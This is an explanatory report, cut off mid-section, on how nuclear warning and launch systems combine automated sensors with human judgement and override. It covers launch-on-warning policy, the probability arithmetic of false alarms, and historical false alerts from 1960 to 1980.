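# Automation and human override in nuclear warning and launch systems

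## From a detected missile to a launch order

A nuclear warning and launch system is the set of sensors, computers, communication links, command posts and procedures that a nuclear-armed state uses to detect incoming missiles and order the launch of its own weapons. Specialists call it nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and each runs its system differently. The American system is by far the best documented.

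Machines have been part of this process from the beginning. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) begins its history in 1955 with a line of 57 radar stations that the United States and Canada developed around the Arctic Circle to watch for Soviet bombers. SAGE, one of the first computer networks, linked warning data to the centres that controlled fighters and anti-aircraft missiles. In 1957 the Soviet Union developed an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) that could reach the United States in under thirty minutes, and the bomber radars could not detect it. The Air Force added missile-warning radars by 1961 and infrared satellites in the 1970s. Later programmes were also added piecemeal, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites one estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the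 air and in space. People still assess the warning, decide whether to launch and turn the keys. The dispute over automation is about how many of those jobs people should keep when an attack may leave them only minutes.

### The chain, link by link

Missile detection is automated. A ballistic missile's engines emit a large plume of hot gas in the first minutes of flight, and infrared sensors on the US Space-Based Infrared System satellites detect it almost at once. According to Knight-Boyle (2025) in *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, the satellites send their data to ground stations for processing. The stations immediately send the result to three places: NORAD, the US-Canadian warning command in Colorado Springs; Strategic Command in Omaha, which is responsible for the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon.

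People become involved at the next step, when warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command study the data and tell their commanders how confident they are that an attack is under way. They also consider other intelligence and the political situation, since the same plume is more alarming during a crisis. Roughly ten minutes after launch, ground radars with a range of about 3,000 miles may pick up the missiles in mid-flight, giving the teams a second kind of evidence based on different physics. The rule that requires both kinds is called dual phenomenology.

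If the teams are confident enough, officers open a conference. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that progressively more senior people join until, if necessary, the president comes on the line. In a massive surprise attack, the officer running the Pentagon centre would probably bring in the president immediately.

The president alone makes the decision and may ask for advice but need not take it. A military aide who is always nearby carries a book of prepared strike options. The president can pick one, ask planners for a new one (feasible in a crisis only if it involves few weapons), or do nothing until the warheads land. Experts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to choose.

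The president then reads out a code from a card, and officers at the command centre check it to confirm that the order is genuine. They turn the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which contains the chosen plan, the time of launch, and codes that authenticate the order and unlock the weapons. Sending it can take as little as a minute. Launch crews take sealed cards from their safes and compare the codes on them with those in the message.

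Launch requires people, but only a few. Five crews of two officers oversee each squadron of 50 silo missiles. The officers in a crew turn their keys together, which counts as one vote, and two votes are enough to launch the missiles even if the other three crews refuse. Machines do everything after the keys turn. Silo missiles can launch about two minutes after the crews receive the order, while submarines need about fifteen.

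### Why launch before the warheads arrive

Launch on warning means launching nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has exploded. The alternative, riding out an attack, means waiting for the explosions before deciding on retaliation. US documents often prefer the phrase "launch under attack". Officials who use it generally mean a launch after more than one kind of sensor has confirmed the attack, and they keep "launch on warning" for a launch on the first report. This report uses "launch on warning" for both, because both are launches based on sensor data before any warhead has landed.

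Silo-based missiles create an incentive to launch early because they sit in fixed, known positions where an accurate warhead can destroy them. Knight-Boyle calls the American silo missiles sitting ducks and argues that they put the president in a use-it-or-lose-it mindset, since the only way to save them from an incoming strike is to fire them. Submarines at sea and mobile launchers on land are far harder to find. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, retired Lieutenant General John Shanahan (2025) gives the usual view that they are the most survivable part of a retaliatory force.

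A state with submarines on patrol can therefore retaliate without launching on warning. Firing early would save its silo missiles but not its cities, because a counterstrike cannot stop warheads already in flight.

An attacker might aim at the leaders who could order retaliation, or at their links to the forces, which strategists call decapitation. A surviving submarine is not much of a deterrent if it cannot receive orders. The United States keeps airborne command posts in case of such an attack, and one type, the E-6B, can launch silo missiles if the control centres on the ground are out of action. Even so, Cortino and Murphy note that experts frequently doubt how well the communication links would hold up once an attack had begun. That doubt is a better argument for early launch than the vulnerability of silos, but it is equally an argument for sturdier links.

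No one can recall a missile that was launched too early. A ballistic missile's engines burn for a few minutes and drop away. The warheads then coast on a path largely set by their speed and direction at burnout, and they cannot turn back. Test missiles carry a radio receiver that lets safety officers destroy them in flight, but missiles on alert do not, partly because an enemy who learned the signal could use it too. Bomber crews, by contrast, can be ordered back after takeoff.

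### False alarms and missed attacks

A warning system can raise a false alarm, reporting an attack that is not happening, or it can miss a real attack by failing to report it or reporting it too late to be of use.

Suppose a warning system combines its evidence into a score *x* and raises the alarm when *x* exceeds a threshold *t*. The chance of a false alarm is then P(*x* > *t* | no attack), and the chance of a missed attack is P(*x* ≤ *t* | attack). Raising *t* makes false alarms rarer but missed attacks more common. Designers cannot eliminate both errors by adjusting *t* as long as harmless events, such as a satellite launch or a computer fault, sometimes score as high as a real attack.

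Adding a second sensor changes the trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks but does not remove it. Suppose two independent sensors each give a false alarm in 1 per cent of cases and miss 10 per cent of real attacks (the figures are invented). If the alarm needs both sensors to agree, false alarms fall to 0.01 per cent but misses rise to 19 per cent. If either sensor is enough, misses fall to 1 per cent but false alarms rise to about 2 per cent. Better sensors and more time to look reduce both kinds of error, but a state planning to launch on warning has very little time.

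Attacks are also rare. If the chance of a false alarm on a given day were one in a thousand and the chance of a real attack one in a million, only about one alarm in a thousand would be real, even if the system never missed an attack. So far, every warning of a nuclear missile attack has been false. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the US Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that confidence in a warning can be very high but that "there is almost no such thing as absolute certainty".

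The certainty a state should want before launching depends on what it would lose by waiting. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *L* the loss from having waited if it is, and *W* the loss from having launched if it is not. Launching early makes sense only if *pL* > (1 − *p*)*W*. Even when *p* is 90 per cent, *L* must exceed a ninth of *W*, which is the loss from a nuclear war that the launch itself would start. If the attack is real, a state with safe submarines and sound communications loses mainly silo missiles by waiting, but a state with its whole arsenal in silos loses its ability to retaliate and will therefore be tempted to act on weaker evidence.

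Defenders of launch on warning can object that this calculation leaves out deterrence. American planners built their system in the Cold War on the belief that Moscow would not try a surprise attack if it expected the president to respond before the warheads landed. On that view, the option helps prevent an attack even on days when no alarm sounds. This benefit may be real, but it is hard to measure, and a state that also has submarines would have to show how much its silos add to deterrence.

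Launch systems face a similar tension. Under American planners' "always/never" requirement, the weapons must always fire when the president orders it, under any conditions, and must never fire by accident or without that order. Cortino and Murphy describe these two aims as opposed. Extra locks and checks help prevent accidental or unauthorized launches, but each could also stop a genuine order from being carried out.

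### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Three phrases describe how much control a person has over a machine. With a human in the loop, nothing happens until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself unless a supervising person stops it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can approve or stop it. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) traces the usual American wording to a 2012 Pentagon definition for weapons in general, under which an operator must select and authorise specific targets.

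The phrases apply to single steps, and a long chain can mix them. American satellites detect missile plumes and pass on the data automatically, but no missile leaves its silo until officers turn keys. The chain as a whole is therefore a semi-automated system, meaning that machines carry out some steps alone and at least one step still needs a person.

An override is the power of an authorised person to stop, change or refuse what a system or procedure is about to do. A president who declines to launch after hearing the warning is using an override, and so is a duty officer who has the authority to judge an alarm false and stops it from going further. Missile crews fit the definition less clearly, because two officers who refuse to turn their keys withhold their own part but cannot stop the launch if two other crews vote for it. Giving approval is not an override, and a person who learns of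 an action only after it has become irreversible does not have one. Where a human is merely on the loop, the override is the only form of human control, and its effectiveness is limited by the time and information the human has.

Governments use the terms "human in the loop", "human on the loop" and "human control" loosely. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) found limited clarity about what they mean and about national positions. In May 2026, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop in all cases for "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. Read literally, "informing" would include the satellites and ground computers, which already work without anyone's approval. The promise presumably means that officers will keep assessing what the machines send them.

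### Where the United States, Russia and China stand

The United States keeps launch on warning as an option but does not require the president to use it. It has around 3,700 warheads, according to a Federation of American Scientists count cited in Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025), and it keeps its silo missiles on high alert. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that he planned no new Nuclear Posture Review because the 2018 one was sufficient, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U.S. Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026). His department is instead conducting a less formal "nuclear strategy review" (Arms Control Association, *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, 2026). Officials previewed some of the results in August, and the Arms Control Association (2026) reported that new guidance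 would give more weight to tactical weapons and limited strikes. Those changes affect what a president could choose to fire, which is a separate question from whether to fire before impact.

Russia has about 4,300 warheads. Its published doctrine, which President Putin revised in November 2024, allows nuclear use on reliable information that ballistic missiles are heading for Russia or its allies, which is effectively a launch-on-warning policy. Public evidence is much less clear about how quickly Russian leaders would act on such information. Moscow told the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear affairs. During the Cold War it also deployed Perimeter, a system for passing on launch authority if contact with the leadership was lost. New START, the treaty that had limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed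 strategic warheads each, expired in February 2026. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, discuss its expiry alongside Russia's work on hypersonic gliders, nuclear-powered cruise missiles and a nuclear anti-satellite weapon. Without the treaty's limit, either country may load more warheads onto its silo missiles, which would make each silo a more valuable target and increase the pressure to launch its missile before an attack could destroy it.

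China's posture is changing more than any other country's. For decades it kept a small force and expected to ride out an attack. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) now describes an effort to build an "early warning counterstrike" capability, which it likens to launch on warning. China's infrared satellites can reportedly detect an incoming ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes, and large ground radars can probably corroborate it. In December 2024 Chinese forces fired several ICBMs in quick succession from a training centre, as such a counterstrike would require. The Pentagon thinks they have probably loaded more than 100 silos with missiles meant for this role. Its report is cautious, saying that China "probably made progress" in 2024 and will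 keep training for the rest of the decade. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the stockpile at approximately 600 warheads, and the Pentagon expects more than 1,000 by 2030. The Washington Times (2026) reported in April that, according to a senior American general, China also keeps its nuclear missiles at higher readiness than it used to.

Observers disagree about the motive for China's buildup. Many in Washington see a sprint towards parity. Zhang (2026) uses Chinese sources in *China's Nuclear Buildup* to argue that the size and shape of the force have always followed the leadership's view of who the main adversary is. Fear for the missiles' survival would fit that reading. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, describes a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies in which military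 researchers worry that American AI could help find and strike China's missiles. Expecting an enemy to find the missiles would give commanders a reason to launch them early.

China maintains its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. An early warning counterstrike is compatible with that promise if the enemy has already launched, but a counterstrike on a false alarm would be first use.

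## How sensor signals become an attack assessment

Much of what the public knows about how American officers judge a warning comes from a Senate inquiry. After NORAD's computers falsely reported attacks in November 1979 and June 1980, the chairman of the Armed Services Committee asked two senators to investigate. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes the warning process and counts how often officers had reached each stage.

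### From a hot plume to a radar track

After an infrared satellite detected a burning rocket motor, software compared the signal with signatures from earlier Soviet launches. Other sources on the ground and in the atmosphere can produce similar signals. In one case listed by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, operators mistook a fire at a broken gas pipeline for an enemy laser jamming a satellite's sensor. NORAD kept the sensitivity high to avoid missing a launch, so officers had to examine a great many detections that turned out to be harmless.

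Marsh's naval master's thesis, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (1985), gives times for these steps. Within about 30 seconds of launch, a "quick look" report flags a possible missile. Over the next minute and a half, the system estimates the launch point and direction. Half a minute later, it classifies the event as a threat or not, still using data from only one kind of sensor.

Radar supplies the other kind. It sends out radio pulses and times the echoes, so it detects the missile itself rather than the heat of its motor. Computers use a series of echoes to project where the object will land. Dual phenomenology works because the two methods tend to fail for different reasons. For example, sunlight on a cloud can fool an infrared sensor but does not produce a missile's radar echo, while an old rocket body falling from orbit produces an echo but has no burning motor. Marsh estimated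 that radar would find a Soviet ICBM between five and a half and nine and a half minutes after launch, depending on its trajectory. NORAD's commander would then need about 30 seconds to tell the president whether his confidence in the warning was high, which required detection by both kinds of sensor, or low.

An ICBM took about 30 minutes to arrive. Marsh allowed six minutes for sending and carrying out a launch order, and calculated that the president would have 14 to 18 minutes to decide, well above the ten minutes or less that experts now estimate. A missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive in 12 minutes. With the same six minutes set aside for the launch order, a president who waited for radar confirmation, the best protection against false alarms, would have no time left to decide.

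In 1980 sensor data went to four command posts: NORAD, Strategic Air Command in Omaha (which ran the bombers and silo missiles), the Pentagon centre and a backup in Maryland. The satellites and the main radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles fed all four directly. The other sensors sent their data to NORAD, which analysed them and passed the results to the other three posts. Duty officers outside NORAD could therefore compare two sets of data on any submarine missile attack, one directly from the sensors and one from NORAD's computers. A mismatch between the two helped expose the June 1980 alarms as false.

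### The three conferences

When the data were ambiguous or suggested an attack, officers at the four posts conferred in set stages. Any of the duty officers could call a missile display conference, which brought them together. It ended when NORAD's commander judged whether the data showed a threat. If he saw a possible threat, the next stage was a threat assessment conference, which added senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Its participants could order protective steps, such as preparing aircraft for take-off. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president.

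Almost every case stopped at the first stage, the display conference. In 1979 officers held 1,544 routine display conferences, which dealt with harmless launches, other detections and changes to the sensors, and 78 on possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 on possible threats. Over those eighteen months they held 147 display conferences on possible threats but only four threat assessment conferences, and they had never held a missile attack conference.

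A falling rocket body triggered the first of the four threat assessment conferences, in October 1979, and simulated attack data in a live computer triggered the second. The third came in March 1980, after Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise and one of them produced an unusual "threat fan", the spread of places where it might land. A faulty chip caused the fourth, in June.

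Marsh obtained NORAD's own counts for a longer period:

| Year | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

The number of conferences on possible threats rose almost sixfold, which Marsh attributes to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference. Threat assessment conferences ceased after 1980, probably because NORAD began to check with the sensor site first and to stop there if the site had detected nothing. The counts depend on NORAD's rules as much as on what its sensors picked up, so they are a poor measure of how close anyone came to war.

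Hart and Goldwater also wanted one command to judge whether an attack was under way and another to be responsible for the response, since both jobs would fall in the same few minutes of extreme pressure. The officers and officials they asked agreed, although there had been little or no formal study of the question.

### The rules in a later instruction

Comparable counts for recent years are not public. However, in 2018 the Nautilus Institute obtained a partly redacted Strategic Command instruction on missile warning, dated September 2011, under the Freedom of Information Act. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) goes through it point by point. Strategic Command may have replaced the instruction since, but a U.S. Space Force (2022) directive gives the units that run the sensors much the same job.

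The instruction divides warning into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means picking out a launch from among auroras, solar glare and known satellites. Discrimination means working out whether the launch threatens the United States or its interests, and notification means sending the result to the command centres. Operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports at each stage, but according to the instruction, the potential for such reports "can never be eliminated".

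Strategic Command applies two standards of proof to data from largely the same satellites. For a nuclear attack on North America, the instruction allows "little room for error". For shorter-range missiles aimed at American forces abroad, regional commanders have chosen "assured" warning, accepting more false reports in order to get them out fast. This is sensible for troops who only need to take cover. Hayes worries that, because the equipment is shared, a fault or misreading in a regional war could spread into the system that warns the president. The workload is also far heavier in such a war. Crews at the satellite control base in Colorado see between six and 20 missiles on a quiet shift, while recent wars have produced hundreds in a day.

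In peacetime, an operator in the regional warning system must take two separate actions to release a missile report, such as pressing the release button twice. In a crisis or a war, the site commander may drop the second action. Short flight times explain this rule, but it removes a check on accidental reports when they could do the most harm. The definitions of error also give operators trained on them some reason to report when in doubt. An operator who releases a false report must cancel it and tell the users, whereas failing to release a valid one counts as "mission failure".

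The instruction also grades coverage by colour, rating the infrared or radar system green if it covers at least 75 per cent of the area from which a threat might come. A green status can therefore leave up to a quarter of that area unwatched. Hayes objects more broadly to the drafters' repeated use of "unambiguous" to describe the information that leaders should receive. Real warning data are usually degraded, and he calls it misleading "if not delusional" to plan as though they won't be.

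### How far to believe a confirmed warning

Suppose a satellite reports a launch and radar confirms it. Because attacks are so rare, even that warning may be false. Let *a* be the expected number of real attacks per year, *f* the number of suspicious detections per year that are not attacks, and *c* the chance that the second sensor wrongly confirms one of those. If the sensors never miss a real attack, the probability *p* that a confirmed warning is real is

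*p* = *a* / (*a* + *fc*)

This is Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, written in yearly rates.

This illustrative example assumes one real attack per 1,000 years, 78 suspicious detections a year (*f*, taken from the 1979 count), and a second sensor that wrongly confirms one in 1,000 of those detections. False confirmations then occur 0.078 times a year and real attacks 0.001 times a year, so a confirmed warning is real about 1.3 per cent of the time. That is about a thousand times the figure before confirmation, which was about 0.0013 per cent, but the warning is still almost certainly false.

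That calculation assumes that whatever caused a false detection by the first sensor is unlikely to cause one by the second. If the two share a source of error, such as a computer or a software fault, their agreement is weak evidence of an attack. If the second wrongly confirms one detection in ten, for example, the probability falls to about 0.013 per cent.

If a crisis makes an attack 100 times more likely, a warning confirmed by the good second sensor is real about 56 per cent of the time, even though the sensors have not changed. Officers are therefore right to consider the political situation. But even at 56 per cent, the rule in the previous section supports launching early only if the loss from waiting through a real attack exceeds three-quarters of the loss from starting a nuclear war by mistake.

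A crisis is also likely to change the other inputs. Forces disperse, exercise and test their weapons, and operators may report things they would have ignored a month earlier. If suspicious detections rise tenfold along with the risk of attack, the 56 per cent figure drops to about 11 per cent. If the crisis comes with shared faults instead, it drops to 1.3 per cent, the same as the starting figure in the calm example.

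One objection is that nobody knows the true rate of nuclear attack, and the one-in-1,000-years figure could be wrong by a factor of ten or more either way. A better objection is that officers see more than a yes or a no, including how many missiles there are, where they came from and whether the pattern makes military sense. Marsh thought a massive launch would be easier to judge than a single missile, and two independent sensors that tracked hundreds of warheads on plausible paths would surely be wrong far less often than once in 1,000. This objection is strong for a large attack but much weaker for a small one, such as a decapitation strike with a few missiles, which would look a lot like a typical false alarm.

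### When two alarms coincide

Two unrelated false alarms can also happen at the same time and appear to support each other. Suppose alarms occur at random at a rate of *r* per year and each lasts *t* years. On average, *rt* new alarms start during each one, so overlaps occur about *r*²*t* times a year. With 78 ten-minute alarms a year, that is 0.116 overlaps a year, or one in about nine years. If satellites and radars each produced half of the alarms, half of the overlaps would involve both kinds of sensor, or about one every 17 years.

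Marsh did a similar calculation and got a wait of 19,467 years. She counted only alarms serious enough for a threat assessment conference, about one a year, and required two half-hour alarms to overlap by at least three minutes, the shortest time in which the United States could launch. She used the same formula, *r*²*t*, with *r* equal to one and *t* equal to 27 minutes. Almost all of the difference between nine years and 19,467 comes from the choice of *r*, which the formula squares.

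The mathematician Linn Sennott and her colleague Brian Crissey had instead counted every display conference on a possible threat as a false alarm. In their simulation and queueing models, as Marsh describes them, war began if officers took too long to resolve one. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) then concluded in *Accidental Nuclear War* that under launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises. Marsh objected that NORAD did not define false alarms that way and that such models left out the people who check them. She was right that most of those conferences ended quickly. But her own estimate treats alarms as independent and evenly spread over time, while real alarms cluster when the sun is at a certain angle, a component is wearing out or two countries are in a crisis.

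Turner's *Remarks on Warning System Specifications and Structures* (1969) examined how to correlate several warning systems and what their false-warning rates would be. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) combined a model of randomly arriving alarms with fault trees, diagrams of how separate failures can lead to one outcome. With more elaborate models, someone still has to decide which events count as alarms and how independent they are.

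A coincidence fooled American radar operators on 28 October 1962, as the Cuban missile crisis was ending. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Six Close Calls During the Cuban Missile Crisis* describes how a radar station at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported to NORAD that a missile from Cuba was heading for Florida. The operators rechecked the data, which still indicated an attack. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Attack on Tampa* says the missile was predicted to hit Tampa at 9:02 in the morning, but no explosion came. Someone had been running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon and appeared on the radar.

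Neither event alone would have been alarming. For two kinds of event with rates *r*₁ and *r*₂ and durations *t*₁ and *t*₂, overlaps occur about *r*₁*r*₂(*t*₁ + *t*₂) times a year, and satellites cross a radar's view so often that a realistic test will sooner or later coincide with one. Rechecking did not help, because the operators were looking at the same contaminated data again. NORAD learned that the warning was false when the expected explosion did not happen. It could take the risk of waiting because the warning was of a single missile. The United States had no launch-detection satellites in service that could have shown sooner whether a missile had been launched.

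### Alarms caused by real objects and real light

In several other cases, the sensors worked and detected something real. The earliest involved the new missile-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, in October 1960. The radar picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). A radar calculates distance from an echo's delay. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds to return, and by then the radar has sent out more pulses. Software that matches the echo to one of these later pulses will place the object much too close. The report reached NORAD headquarters, where officers soon recognised it as false. By the usual account, they doubted it partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time.

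On 3 October 1979, the radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, which watched the Pacific for submarine-launched missiles, picked up a discarded rocket body in a low orbit that was about to decay. The computers treated it as a new launch and predicted an impact. The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* confirms that the report led to a threat assessment conference, one level below the president. Dual phenomenology catches this kind of error well, because an unpowered object has no fresh infrared plume to match the radar track.

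The designers of the Soviet satellite system Oko ("eye") tried to avoid reflected sunlight. Forden explains in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that Oko satellites looked at the Earth's edge, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space, whereas American satellites look down at the whole face of the Earth. Light from clouds would also have to pass through more air at that angle, which should have dimmed it. Shortly after midnight Moscow time on 26 September 1983, the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up so that high clouds reflected as much sunlight as possible towards the sensor. The system reported several missile launches.

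Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker that monitored the satellites. By his own account, which Forden quotes, he did not report the alert to his superiors because nobody would start a war with only five missiles. His instructors had repeatedly told him to expect a massive strike. It is less certain whether he prevented a war, a question discussed in a 2022 post in the blog archive of *Russian strategic nuclear forces*, a site run by the analyst Pavel Podvig. Forden suggests that the Soviet command may have been unwilling to start a war based on a warning from a new system. He also thinks that if the system had falsely detected hundreds of launches, rather than a handful, it might have led to a real one.

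The Soviet Union later put warning satellites into geostationary orbit, apparently to view the missile fields from a second angle. Sunlight would be unlikely to dazzle satellites at both angles at once. But this fix was aimed only at the sunlight problem, and two satellites that both rely on infrared could still fail together for other reasons.

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a real rocket, which Norwegian and American scientists had launched from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. It climbed to nearly 930 miles and, to the crews, resembled a Trident missile from an American submarine, on a path suited to exploding a warhead high in the atmosphere and blinding their radars. Slides by the physicist Postol (2022) show that X-rays from such an explosion would strip electrons from the air 60 to 80 kilometres up, creating a charged layer that absorbs radar signals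 and could hide an incoming attack.

The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had for the first time activated his nuclear briefcase, which connects the Russian president with his military advisers. The rocket was heading away from Russia, and Forden is fairly confident that Russian satellites showed no launches from the American missile fields. The scientists' side had issued a notice before the launch, but it evidently was not enough for the radar crews to rule out an attack.

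Dual phenomenology would not have cleared up this alarm by itself. A research rocket has a hot motor and returns a radar echo, so two perfect sensors would both have detected it. The same is true of the Soviet training missiles of March 1980. Sensors can detect a rocket and show roughly where it is going, but people have to judge what it is for. There is also no safe rule about numbers, because officers can reasonably draw different conclusions from a small number of missiles depending on the attack they have in mind. Petrov dismissed five missiles because he thought no one would start a war with so few, while the radar crews in 1995 worried about one because a single warhead might have been the start of an attack.

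### Gaps in Russian coverage

Yeltsin could check the radar report because Russia had inherited working satellites. Forden writes that they still watched the American missile fields around the clock in 1995. They spent much of their time high above northern Europe, on elongated orbits that took them nearly a tenth of the way to the moon. The first-generation satellites were built to watch those fields at a glancing angle, so Russia relied largely on radar to detect launches from submarines.

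The break-up of the Soviet Union also opened gaps in the radar network, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Design and operation of the EKS Kupol system*. Russia has since built new radars, but it was slow to replace the satellites. Hendrickx writes in *EKS* that the economic crisis of the 1990s blocked any new project until the turn of the century. Russia kept flying the old satellite types until the early 2010s, largely using hardware left over from the Soviet era. Their successor, EKS, uses satellites called Tundra, which specialists believe can look straight down at the Earth and detect a launch against that background. The full design has ten satellites, some in geosynchronous orbit.

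Russia has launched six of these satellites, and outsiders are unsure how many still work. Podvig's site counted four working satellites in January 2024 and three by March 2025. Russian strategic nuclear forces (2025) judged that the three might still cover possible launch areas in the northern hemisphere, though not very reliably. In December 2025, Russian strategic nuclear forces (2025) suggested that only Cosmos-2552 might still be functioning, because two others had stopped correcting their orbits. A few days later, the site reported that the satellites "may not be dead yet". Its status page, Russian strategic nuclear forces' *Early warning*, lists four as possibly operational in January 2026, including one that the site had thought in late 2024 was no longer working.

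These swings show how hard it is to assess a warning satellite from outside. Observers can track its orbit but cannot see whether its sensor is working. On the favourable count, four satellites could keep all potential launch areas in view continuously, although reliable detection would probably take the full ten, according to the site. If the unfavourable count is right, there are long periods when Russian commanders would first learn of an attack from radar. American missile-warning radars of the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes' notice, and satellites later raised this to between 25 and 30. By that measure, a commander who depends on radar alone would have about half the time to judge a warning and no infrared evidence to check it against.

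## False attack data created inside the warning network, 1979 and 1980

The alarms of 1960, 1983 and 1995 began when a sensor detected something real. In 1979 and 1980, however, computers and communications equipment inside the network sent American command posts several reports of attacks that no satellite or radar had detected. NORAD told Hart and Goldwater that random failures of this kind might happen two or three times a year, but nobody kept records of them before June 1980.

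At least one earlier false warning occurred on 21 June 1978, when the Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference. NORAD took seven minutes to trace the warning to a computer mistake in a radar system. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, told the president's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, that an attack had been very unlikely from the start. The radar was one of the last in the warning sequence, so other sensors should have reported first.

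### 9 November 1979: a test on a live system

NORAD was then bringing a new computer system, 427M, into service inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, and tested software on the machines that handled live warnings. Its staff had recognised the problem and asked for a separate test computer. They did not get one because of "lack of funds", according to a record of a briefing for Senator Hart that the National Security Archive obtained.

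On the morning of 9 November, a test scenario put a convincing simulation of a Soviet attack on the live displays. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. According to the National Security Archive, the screens showed 1,400 missiles, more than 200 of them from submarines. The network automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, so they saw the same attack as NORAD.

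Ten fighters took off, as did the airborne command post from which the president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Accounts differ on how the nuclear forces responded. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that nobody had ordered any of them to a higher state of alert. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reports that missile crews received the warning and strapped themselves into their chairs, and Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Crews may have heard the warning without getting a formal order, which would reconcile Brown's account with that of Forden and colleagues but not with Kimball's.

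Officers disproved the alarm by checking the sensors. According to Brown's report to the president, which Odom (1979) forwarded to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm*, staff at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that their direct sensor data did not match the attack on the screens. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars showed no submarine missiles. By Brown's count, officers had conclusively judged the alarm false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes between the first test data and NORAD's formal assessment. Either figure would have left little time to respond to a real attack, since a missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive in 12 minutes.

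The investigation never established that anyone at NORAD had loaded the wrong tape, though newspapers reported it and UPI (2019) still blamed a lieutenant colonel for putting a war games tape into the wrong machine. A tape may well have been involved, since the State Department told NATO allies that part of a test tape had been transmitted by mistake. A review board, similar to those that investigate aircraft accidents, spent about four months on the case. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported that the exact failure of a device called the Message Generator Recorder "could not be replicated", and he did not know whether the cause was human error, computer error or both. The tape story also leaves out the fact that the system should not have been used for testing.

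Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially concerned by reports that nobody had told Carter or Brown at the time. Odom's *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert* calls the letter "an opening shot in a propaganda campaign". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet policy, thought Brezhnev's concern was reasonable and complained of "complacency" in Washington about false alarms.

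### March 1980: test data again

Brown assured Carter that the November error could not recur, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. Within four months, test data entered the network as real data twice in two days. Memos in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describe both incidents.

On 5 March, technicians were testing a new radar on the west coast that was not yet in service. The first two simulations went well, but during the third, the radar's computer matched a simulated target to a real one and reported it to NORAD, which called a display conference within about a minute. On 6 March, a test involved a ground station in Australia that handled infrared satellite data. Someone at the station put a switch in the wrong position, and test data went out as real. The Joint Chiefs' draft attributes the error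 to the operator in Australia, while a Pentagon official's memo attributes it to a wrong instruction from Colorado.

Officers recognised both errors at once and no forces reacted. A general was monitoring each test. On 6 March the participants were also already connected by telephone and had received 72 hours' notice. Advance notice was the core of Brown's remedy. These precautions limited the effects of the mistakes but did not prevent them.

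### June 1980: zeros into twos

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines between them were working. When there was nothing to report, it sent filler messages in the same format as a real attack report, with zeros in the spaces for the numbers of missiles.

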